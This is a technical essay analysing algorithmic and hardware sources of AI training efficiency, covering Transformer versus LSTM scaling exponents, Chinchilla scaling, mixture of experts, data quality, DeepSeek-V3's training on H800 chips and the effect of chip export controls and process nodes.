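An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and has to store whatever it will need later in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can use every earlier token directly, through attention, and during training it can process all the tokens of a text at once.

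To see whether its advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each architecture, they fitted a formula to the lowest loss achieved with each amount of compute:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls as compute rises, at a rate set by the exponent α, which was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

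This small difference has a large effect. To halve the removable part of the loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/α), which is about 1,700 for the Transformer and 31,000 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore becomes about 18 times as large with every halving. If a developer gives the Transformer 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much as before to match the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain thus grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, whereas it would stay constant if the exponents were equal.

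The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew as the removable loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times from the original Transformer's translation results.

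By contrast, the early and modern Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, 0.089 and 0.093, and the choice of optimiser also made little difference to it. Six years of refinements after 2017 seem to have shifted the scaling curve slightly without making it much steeper.

None of these figures includes the Transformer's effect on GPU utilisation. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves many of a GPU's arithmetic units idle. The switch to Transformers therefore probably reduced training time by more than it reduced the number of operations.

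### Chinchilla scaling

Developers can also waste compute by choosing the wrong model size. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule became known as *Chinchilla scaling*, after the model they trained with it.

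Later researchers traced the earlier advice to experiments on small models, to parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count, and to a warm-up period that had the same length in every run. The error hardly mattered at the scale of those experiments but became expensive as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the newer rule, which gives:

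| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

These gains are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the Chinchilla formula for loss is exactly right and that developers had followed the 2020 advice. For many models, it is unclear whether developers did so.

### A gain of 3,360, mostly from two sources

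To compare their results with Ho and colleagues' 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Source | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two gains that grow with compute make up 88% of the total on a log scale. "Everything else" includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, taken from other papers. The total corresponds to a gain of about 2.1 times per year and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The missing factor might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations that the study didn't test.

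The total of 3,360 is very uncertain, because no LSTM in the study used much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's review, Ho doubts that a trend measured on such small models must continue that far. With the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, a 25% change in the difference between the two exponents could put the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The total has also changed since the paper's first version, from November 2025, which gave 6,930.

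Tuning could also change the exponents themselves. Researchers took years to find good ways to scale Transformers, and few people have made a similar effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, but they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, their training sequences were only 128 tokens long, too short to reveal much of attention's advantage on longer texts.

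The conclusion that much of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the estimated total of 3,360 times. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range of the experiments, algorithmic progress may have produced a gain of only about 20 times. Developers obtained the remaining factor of 168, or 63% of the total on a log scale, only because they also had far more compute. An analyst who counted the algorithms first and the compute second would credit this factor to compute.

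Gundlach and colleagues compare the 20-fold gain from algorithms for small models with Moore's law, which they take as a doubling every two years, or 32-fold in a decade. By that measure, hardware improved faster than algorithms for small models. Actual chips improved faster still, with dense 16-bit throughput rising 254-fold in the decade from NVIDIA's K20X to its H100, though finer nodes contributed only a factor of 2.5 to 19. So for small models, better chips as a whole contributed far more than algorithms, but finer nodes alone probably contributed less.

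### Progress compared with what?

If a gain depends on scale, its growth rate depends on which older algorithm we compare it with. Suppose developers keep using the same modern Transformer with a mixture of experts and multiply training compute by 4.1 each year, the historical rate. Compared with LSTMs, their algorithmic gain grows by 63% per year, because an LSTM would need an increasingly large multiple of the compute to match each larger run. Compared with a *dense* Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

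Both rates correctly describe the same models. The first measures how much worse off developers would be if they had never abandoned LSTMs. None of them would train an LSTM now anyway, so they need the second rate to judge whether next year's methods will make a fixed calculation unnecessary. Byrnes imagined this situation for Transformers, but here the exponents have been measured.

The zero rate is based on the assumption that a mixture of experts is always worth a factor of 2, but later experiments contradict this. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the batch size, the learning rate and the balance between model size and data for both mixture-of-experts and dense models. The gain from a mixture of experts rose with training compute and as the model used a smaller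 share of its experts for each token.

From these trends, Tian and colleagues predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

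That is a good test of the prediction at a scale far closer to the frontier than the LSTM experiments, but it involves only one pair of models. Training time may fall by less than compute, because the chips have to store all 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as in the dense model, and sending tokens to different experts lowers utilisation.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 review, cites another study that puts the gain at 20 with only 10²⁰ FLOP. The size of the gain differs between the two studies, but it grows with compute in both. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 raises the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, though this applies a 2025 design to 2023 training budgets.

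Forethought also estimates how much slower algorithmic progress would have been with fixed compute. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it compares an efficiency gain of about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it actually did, with a gain of 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

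### Data against model recipes

All these comparisons keep the training data fixed. They also measure loss, which is of little use for comparing datasets because repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text. To measure gains from better data, experimenters have to test what the trained models can do.

A set of experiments published in September 2026 did this for models and data from 2019 to 2025. For each year, the experimenters chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from crawls of the whole web that a trained filter selected as likely to improve a model. The experimenters trained combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly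 multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement and model recipes for one-third. Over the six years, the gains average 1.51 times per year from data and 1.24 times per year from model recipes.

But changing data and models together gave a gain of only 1.57 times per year. That is about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44, so these gains don't multiply either. The experimenters describe data and model gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the differences in test scores. That result comes from a single compute budget with one run per combination, and additive effects on scores don't necessarily mean that compute savings multiply. If the 12.0 and the 3.7 each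 describe a change made to the 2019 baseline, Shapley division attributes 72% of the 15-fold gain to data and 28% to models.

The small gain from model recipes is consistent with the small gain Gundlach and colleagues measured for refinements to the Transformer. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest architectural improvement came before the starting date. The NanoGPT speedrun produced a much larger gain at a similar scale, a factor of 35 with fixed data, but its competitors tuned everything to one model and one target.

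The experimenters warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main benefit was to make much larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and the links between chips can become too slow. Changes such as moving the normalisation steps, choosing better starting values and dividing attention into blocks fix these problems. Small runs that don't have these problems don't benefit from the fixes. By this reasoning, part of the growth in N and P that counts as hardware progress would have been useless without algorithmic and systems work.

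The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, a public dataset that includes patents, program code and scientific papers, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText, probably because the tests were questions in ordinary English. The ranking might well be different on programming problems. Newer filters also select pages that resemble useful study material, which suits school-style questions especially well.

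### Do data gains last at larger scales?

A small model can store little, so it benefits when developers remove useless text. A large model has spare capacity and may learn something even from poor pages. If so, the gain from better data would shrink with scale, whereas the gain from Transformers grows.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with random samples of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions of about 670 million tokens, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for longer and longer, repeating the data as needed.

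Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. A model with 15 million parameters looked unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did, and larger models did so sooner. Filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often, and each repetition improves the model less.

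Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to the training data. After enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled documents, perhaps because even scrambled text contains information about which words occur together.

Despite these results, filtering still saves compute at the scale of today's largest runs. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a run would need around 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than those runs use, before training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection might become better than using one standard filter. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The experiments also tested only the removal of web pages, and developers can improve data by adding expert-written examples or text generated by other models.

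Comparisons at an intermediate scale show that data still matters a great deal. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs by NVIDIA that trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, or roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP per model. Models trained on three recent web datasets averaged 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1 across ten tests. This 7-point spread was larger than the improvement from the architectural change that the paper studies, *Canon layers*, which pass information between neighbouring tokens. But all three datasets are already carefully filtered, so the runs don't show how much value filtering itself has lost.

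The same paper describes one way better data can help. In earlier experiments, models often couldn't use a fact to answer questions even after seeing it 100 times in identical wording, but they could when the training text expressed it in varied ways. Developers can therefore get more from the same text by having another model rewrite it, although estimates of training compute rarely include the compute used for rewriting.

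Less formal evidence also favours data. Qwen3, a family of models from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Qwen3's developers used more training text and focused it more closely on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 isn't controlled, because Qwen3 also used more compute. Part of Qwen3's lead may also come from training data that resembles the tests, while Llama 2 may be more accurate on untested subjects, such as obscure forum posts. Matching training data more closely to the tests does save compute on tasks that users care about, such as writing programs, but it doesn't make training more efficient in general.

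### Noise and post-training

Larger experiments don't always give clear results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) examined a common academic set-up, training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Each run takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far more than any run in the September 2026 experiments, but random variation between runs still hid most differences between architectures on standard tests. Architectural studies prefer to measure loss partly because it is less noisy than test scores, but low loss is not the only goal of training.

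Researchers usually try new ideas on small models first, so a method that helps only at scale may never get a larger trial. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A list of published improvements therefore probably includes some that do nothing for frontier models and omits others that would help them.

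These experiments also stop before post-training, where recent models have made some of their largest gains. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model's successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought sees this as a reason to expect the gain to depend on scale, and notes that small models trained this way level off much lower than large ones. But no experiment has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Such an experiment would be hard to design because the result also depends on the data, the initial training and every stage in between.

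## What happens when advanced chips are scarce

Export controls and shortages force some developers to train large models with fewer or weaker chips than their competitors have. These training efforts provide evidence at a scale that controlled experiments rarely reach. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1

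*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reports that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. Initial training took 2.664 million of those hours, an extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, so training lasted about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $5.6 million. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Meta's figure comes from Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page for a smaller model in the same family.

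DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B on the tests that both companies report. It scored 75.9 to Llama's 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 59.1 to 51.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each company ran its own tests, so the conditions may have differed.

We can break down the difference in GPU-hours using T = C / (N × P × U). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives the operations per token for both models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the number of training tokens for Meta's model. We calculated the average speeds below from these figures and the GPU-hours.

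| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token (billion) | 2,448 | 250 | 9.8 | 95% |
| Training tokens (trillion) | 15.6 | 14.8 | 1.05 | 2% |
| Average speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 344 | 369 | 1.07 | 3% |
| GPU-hours (million) | 30.84 | 2.788 | 11.1 | 100% |

The chips worked at nearly the same speed, so almost all of DeepSeek's saving came from a lower C. C was lower mainly because DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token goes to 8 of 256 specialised experts, or 3%, and to one expert that all tokens share. In the controlled comparison described earlier, Tian and colleagues found a more than sevenfold gain with about the same share of experts in use. Their gain also grew with compute,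 and DeepSeek-V3 used far more compute than their models did. The mixture of experts alone could therefore explain most of the factor of 9.8.

Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, so the factor of 11 partly reflects Meta's caution and overstates how far DeepSeek's methods were ahead of everyone else's. A mixture of experts can go wrong, for example when most tokens go to a few experts and the chips holding the other experts sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bonus that affects how many tokens it receives. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones.

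The two models also learned from different text, and the table wouldn't show any gain from the data. Examples from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models also helped DeepSeek-V3 in post-training, and the 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the time spent building those models. DeepSeek states that the total also leaves out all earlier research and trial runs. The total covers only one run of a finished recipe, so it can't be compared with a company's whole research budget.

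Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people have doubted the 2.788 million hours themselves. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the figure with standard formulas for training cost, predicted about 2.5 million, and concluded that DeepSeek did not escape the known scaling laws. The speed per chip is also ordinary for this kind of hardware. The figure is therefore plausible, but the check isn't fully independent because the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek alone, although anyone can count the published model's parameters.

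### A slower link on the same node

The H800 exists because of how the United States wrote its first export rule for AI chips, in October 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the rule covered only chips that met two conditions at once. They had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, and they had to score at least 4,800 on a measure called *total processing performance*:

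total processing performance = peak trillion operations per second × bits per number

The H100 does 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,840, more than three times the limit. NVIDIA kept the same 16-bit speed in the H800 but cut the bandwidth of NVLink, its link between GPUs, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also cut 64-bit throughput, which hardly matters for AI. The H800 is otherwise basically identical to the H100 and uses the same process node. Training DeepSeek-V3 on it therefore tested how well software can cope with slow communication, but not the effect of using an older node.

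A mixture-of-experts model has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication took about as long as the calculation, so chips that waited for the data would have lost half their time. They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds examples into the model from both ends of the chain of chips. Each chip calculates for one group of examples while it exchanges data for another. The chips still waited for about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step while the chain filled and emptied.

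DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Within each eight-GPU server, NVLink carries about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction in practice, while the network between servers carries at most 50 per GPU. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers but sent each token to experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the slower network once for each server, then travels over NVLink to the GPUs holding its experts. This at least halves the worst-case traffic between servers but narrows the choice of experts.

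Moving data took up hardware that could have been doing arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of the streaming multiprocessors on each of DeepSeek's H800s handled communication during training. An H100 has 132, so if the H800 has the same number, communication used up to about 15% of them.

DeepSeek partly made up for this by doing most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so if one value in a large table is unusually big, scaling the table to fit it leaves the small values with almost no precision. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test with long sums. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's software moved the running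 total to more precise 32-bit units after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

In theory, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. But Zhao and colleagues measured 385 to 432 trillion operations per second on each H800 (depending on how one counts the operations in attention), about the same as the 380 to 430 trillion that Meta reached with 16-bit numbers. The extra communication DeepSeek's model needed probably offset much of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. No published run separates the two effects, so we can't quantify either.

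*Multi-head latent attention* has little to do with DeepSeek's cheap training, though accounts of that training often mention it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), for example, credits it along with the mixture of experts and the shorter numbers. The method compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This mostly saves memory when a finished model answers questions, and DeepSeek presents it as a method for efficient inference.

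NVIDIA's later benchmark runs show how much speed a better system could still add. GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 about four times as fast per chip as H800s, although their peak 16-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high and they are made on nearly the same process node. Faster links probably explain part of the difference, and NVIDIA's newer software explains another part.

### Too few chips

DeepSeek could work around the slow link with software, but not the shortage of chips. Its network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been.

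With 16,384 chips and the same utilisation, DeepSeek could have finished the 57-day run in seven days, or used eight times the training compute in the same 57 days. If it had copied Meta's dense design on the chips it had, training would have taken about 19 months, so a mixture of experts was the more attractive choice for a company short of chips.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek case that export controls can't completely keep a country from building models near the frontier, and the evidence supports this well. They also take the case as a sign that better algorithms could keep improving models even if progress in compute suddenly stopped. That goes further than the evidence, because DeepSeek trained on more than 2,000 chips of the same generation as Meta's.

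The saving doesn't remove the advantage of a developer with more chips either. DeepSeek published its methods, so a competitor with 16,384 H100s can adopt them and train the same model about eight times as fast. Better software lowers C for everyone who uses it, but N still differs between developers. It helps a developer catch up only while competitors don't copy it, or if they already use something as good. Josephson adds that the largest algorithmic gains need a lot of compute to find and test, which would make scarce chips a handicap in research too.

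### A performance gap made by regulation

In 2023 the United States tightened its export rules to ban sales of the H800 to China. By the beginning of 2025, the best NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies could buy included the H20, a Hopper chip designed to comply with the rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300, NVIDIA's top chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the total processing performance of the H20. In December 2025 the United States approved exports of the H200 to selected customers, subject to a 25% fee. If China can buy the H200, the ratio drops to 3.54.

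These figures exaggerate the difference for a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, because the B300's high score comes from its fast 4-bit arithmetic. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it has the same score of 15,840. The B300 scores 3.54 times as high as the H200, or about 56,000, and 23.6 times as high as the H20. The H20's score is therefore about 2,370, just under one of the limits in the 2025 rule, 2,400. At that score, the H20 can do at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

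| Compared with the B300 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 23.6 times lower | 3.54 times lower |
| Dense 16-bit throughput | about 17 times lower | about 2.5 times lower |
| Total processing performance per dollar | 5.16 times lower | 2.57 times lower |

Hardly any of this comes from process improvements. The H20 and H200 are both Hopper chips, and the B300 uses an enhanced version of Hopper's process, which accounts for a factor of at most 1.26. NVIDIA deliberately lowered the H20's speed, so a comparison between countries that can buy different NVIDIA chips mostly measures the effect of regulation.

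The per-dollar figures show a smaller disadvantage, and they matter more for a buyer who can get as many chips as it can pay for. Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips in datacentres abroad, which the export rules don't prevent. On the other hand, total processing performance doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues also assume that no supplier outside American control sells a comparable chip, which makes Huawei's chips relevant.

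### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend chips come closer to a real test of an older node. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them on a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm generation. For its finest nodes, TSMC uses *extreme-ultraviolet lithography*, which prints circuits with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines use. SMIC works without it, so it has to split its finest patterns over several exposures, each with its own mask. Every additional exposure takes machine time, has to line up with the earlier ones, and adds a chance of defects. SMIC can still make small transistors this way, but it gets fewer good chips from a factory of a given size.

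Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the Ascend 910C as the best AI chip made in China and the H200 as only marginally more powerful, in both arithmetic and memory. If that is right, the older node hasn't left Huawei far behind NVIDIA's Hopper generation in speed per chip. By TSMC's figures, moving an A100-like chip from 7 nm to 5 nm could raise its throughput by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. Huawei can make up for the older node by using more silicon in each chip, and the 910C combines two dies in one package.

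The gap in quantity is far wider. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. The older node contributes to this gap by lowering the yield and requiring more silicon per chip. Finished dies also need memory, and export rules restrict newer kinds of HBM. Chinese companies make an older version, HBM2, and have announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026.

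Huawei has trained its Pangu language models on Ascend chips, so it is possible to train a large model on chips made on such a process, but we can't infer from this how much the node slows training. To estimate that, we would have to train the same model on Ascend and NVIDIA chips with equally well-tuned software, and even then the result would include differences in chip design, memory and networking.

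### More chips instead of better ones

A developer with slower chips can use more of them. The B300 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H200, and the Ascend 910C is no faster than the H200, so matching one B300 would take at least 2.5 Ascend 910Cs. Matching a rack of 72 B300s would take at least 180. The actual number would be higher because a larger cluster wastes more of its capacity.

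Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B gives some idea of how much computing power is wasted when training is spread over more chips. Each H100 averaged 430 trillion operations per second when Meta used 8,192 of them, but 400 trillion when it used 16,384. The average fell because Meta kept the total batch size constant, so each group of chips had less work to do at a time. Doubling the chips therefore made training 1.86 times as fast.

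Larger clusters also break down more often. Meta's 54-day run on up to 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of them. When one chip fails, nearly all the others have to wait, because every training step needs results from all of them. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster 2.5 times as large would stop about every 75 minutes. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because the run restarted automatically and saved its progress often, so failures reduce the benefit of adding chips but don't eliminate it.

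The extra electricity use is harder to avoid. By TSMC's power figures, the same design uses about 1.4 times as much energy per operation at 7 nm as at 5 nm, and 2.1 times as much as on N3E. SMIC's process may well be less efficient than TSMC's 7 nm. A country with plenty of power can accept a higher electricity bill and use more chips to avoid longer training times. But making those chips requires more wafers, which are already scarce for Huawei.

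### How a node limits the number of chips

A chipmaker prints its dies on round wafers of silicon, 300 millimetres across. About 64 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on one wafer. Some of them will contain a defect, and a simple formula gives the share that don't:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Suppose a mature process leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The yield is then 45%, or 29 good dies per wafer. If a process with more exposures leaves twice as many defects, the yield drops to 20%, or 13 good dies per wafer. The good dies are as fast as before, but the factory makes fewer than half as many. Real yields are higher because chipmakers switch off faulty units and sell the rest of the die. A defect also wastes less silicon when dies are smaller, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, which is one reason to join two dies instead of making one big one.

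A node can therefore have a large effect on training speed while adding little speed per chip. In T = C / (N × P × U), the earlier comparisons of chip generations counted only the node's effect on P. The node also affects how many chips can be made, but that effect appears in N, where it looks like developers simply buying more or fewer chips. Huawei's chip output is small partly because of its process node.

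The same reasoning applies to firms that can buy the best chips. On a mixed chip of fixed size, N3E allows about 1.53 times as much work as N5. If wafers are scarce, moving from N5 to N3E raises total throughput only if N3E supplies more than about 65% as many good dies as N5. With half as many, total throughput would fall by nearly a quarter, even though each chip does more work.

### What limits firms that can buy any chip

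The number of GPUs these firms can run depends on whichever input runs out first. A GPU needs dies cut from a wafer, several stacks of HBM, space on a packaging line to join them, and a datacentre with enough electricity. A chipmaker that is short of memory can't turn extra wafers into GPUs, and even finished GPUs sit idle if the developer can't power them.

The value of a finer node depends on which of these inputs is scarce. The table applies the earlier figures for N5 and N3E to an unchanged design.

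| Scarce input | What has to improve | Gain from N5 to N3E |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Work per wafer | 1.53, multiplied by the change in the supply of good dies |
| Packaging | Work per packaged chip | up to 1.53 |
| HBM | Work per memory stack | about 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Electricity | Work per joule | about 1.5 |

The full gain requires 1.3 times as much power per chip when wafers, packaging or HBM are scarce, and about 50% more circuits when electricity is scarce. The low figure for HBM applies when training already spends much of its time waiting for memory, as in the language-model example in *Defying Moore*.

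Several of these inputs show signs of pressure. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the memory large models need grows by more than 1,000% per year, while the capacity of high-speed memory typically grows by less than 50%. Growth above 1,000% can't last long, but it explains why DeepSeek worked so hard to save memory. Electricity was already a concern for Meta in 2024, when its 16,384 H100 GPUs alone could draw 11.5 megawatts. When thousands of chips stopped or started together, power use across the datacentre could jump by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. NVIDIA's MaxLPS system, which fits more GPUs into a fixed power budget, would make little sense if all its customers were short of chips rather than power.

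The scarce input probably also differs between firms. A finer node saves energy, which helps a company that lacks power because its new datacentre is still waiting for a grid connection. A company with a powered but empty datacentre lacks chips, so a finer node helps it only by bringing more or better chips to market.

New nodes can do that because they come with new production lines. Suppose AI chipmakers can get only 10,000 N5 wafers a month, and TSMC then offers them another 5,000 a month on N3E, with the same yield. If packaging, memory and power keep up, the computing capacity they can produce rises by 77%. Of this, 50 percentage points come from having more wafers and 27 from the better transistors on the N3E wafers. A comparison of chip specifications would leave out the gain from extra wafers, even though it also came from the new node.

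## Models of future progress

By about 2030, developers who can buy any chip will probably have two more generations of TSMC's processes to draw on. After the N2 family come A16 and A14, whose names refer to ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) but are no more literal than the older ones. TSMC announced A16 in 2024 and A14 in 2025, with these dates and claims:

| Step | Planned production | Speed gain | Or power saving | Density |
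|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P to A16 | 2026 | 8–10% | 15–20% | up to 1.10 times |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | up to 15% | up to 30% | over 1.2 times (logic) |

TSMC compares A14 with N2, not with A16, so the gains in the two rows can't be multiplied together. NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs have usually arrived about two years after their process entered production, which would put A14 in frontier training around 2030.

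Multiplying the speed and density gains from 3 nm to N2 and from N2 to A14 gives about 1.8 times as much work from the same area of silicon. That is a gain of 16% per year from 2026 to 2030, close to the upper limit estimated earlier for 2020 to 2024. It is also an upper limit, because it uses TSMC's best figures and the same area would draw about 1.4 times as much power. A developer short of electricity could instead use both steps to save power and get about twice as many operations per joule.

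### What chip design can still add

Chip design has produced most of the hardware gain so far, but some of its largest sources of improvement are nearly exhausted. Developers who train in 8 bits can still double their peak throughput by moving to 4 bits, which allow 16 values per number. The next doubling would require training in 2 bits, with only four values per number. More complex instructions would also add little, since by Dally's figures, removing all the remaining overhead from a 16-bit Tensor Core instruction would save only about a fifth of its energy.

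Dies can't grow much either, since the dies in Blackwell and Rubin are already close to the reticle limit. NVIDIA could join four dies instead of two, but this would mostly move another factor of 2 from N to P, as joining two did with Blackwell.

A package with more dies also has to get rid of more heat. Maximum power per GPU rose from 400 watts for the A100 to between 1,800 and 2,300 watts for Rubin six years later. At that pace, a single GPU would draw roughly 5,000 to 7,000 watts by 2030. Dense 16-bit throughput rose almost 13-fold over the same period, but throughput per watt rose only 2.2- to 2.8-fold.

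Memory bandwidth could limit the gains from adding more arithmetic throughput. If the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured continue, 16-bit throughput will grow sevenfold in four years, while bandwidth will only slightly more than double. Bandwidth has grown faster than that trend in NVIDIA's recent flagships, rising about tenfold from the A100 to Rubin.

Dally is more optimistic, projecting in 2024 a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. His slides give neither a date for this gain nor a derivation, but they describe an experimental NVIDIA chip, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The B200, made on a process from the same family, performs about 8.3 trillion at full power, so a tenfold gain seems possible without a new node.

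That comparison favours the experimental chip, because the chip only runs finished models, measures 0.153 square millimetres and was working on data in which half the entries were zero. It also reached its best efficiency at its lowest voltage. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz, so if the lowest voltage goes with the lowest speed, a developer would need more than ten times as much silicon as at top speed to do the same work in the same time.

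Process improvements will probably account for a larger share of hardware progress once number formats stop shrinking. In Dally's breakdown of the gain from the K20X to the B200, process accounts for 13% of the gain in log terms. That share rises to 22% if the gain from number formats is excluded, and to 44% if the gain from complex instructions is excluded too. The step from Blackwell to Rubin also supports this, since the new node could explain nearly all of the 16-bit gain but at most 58% of the 8-bit gain.

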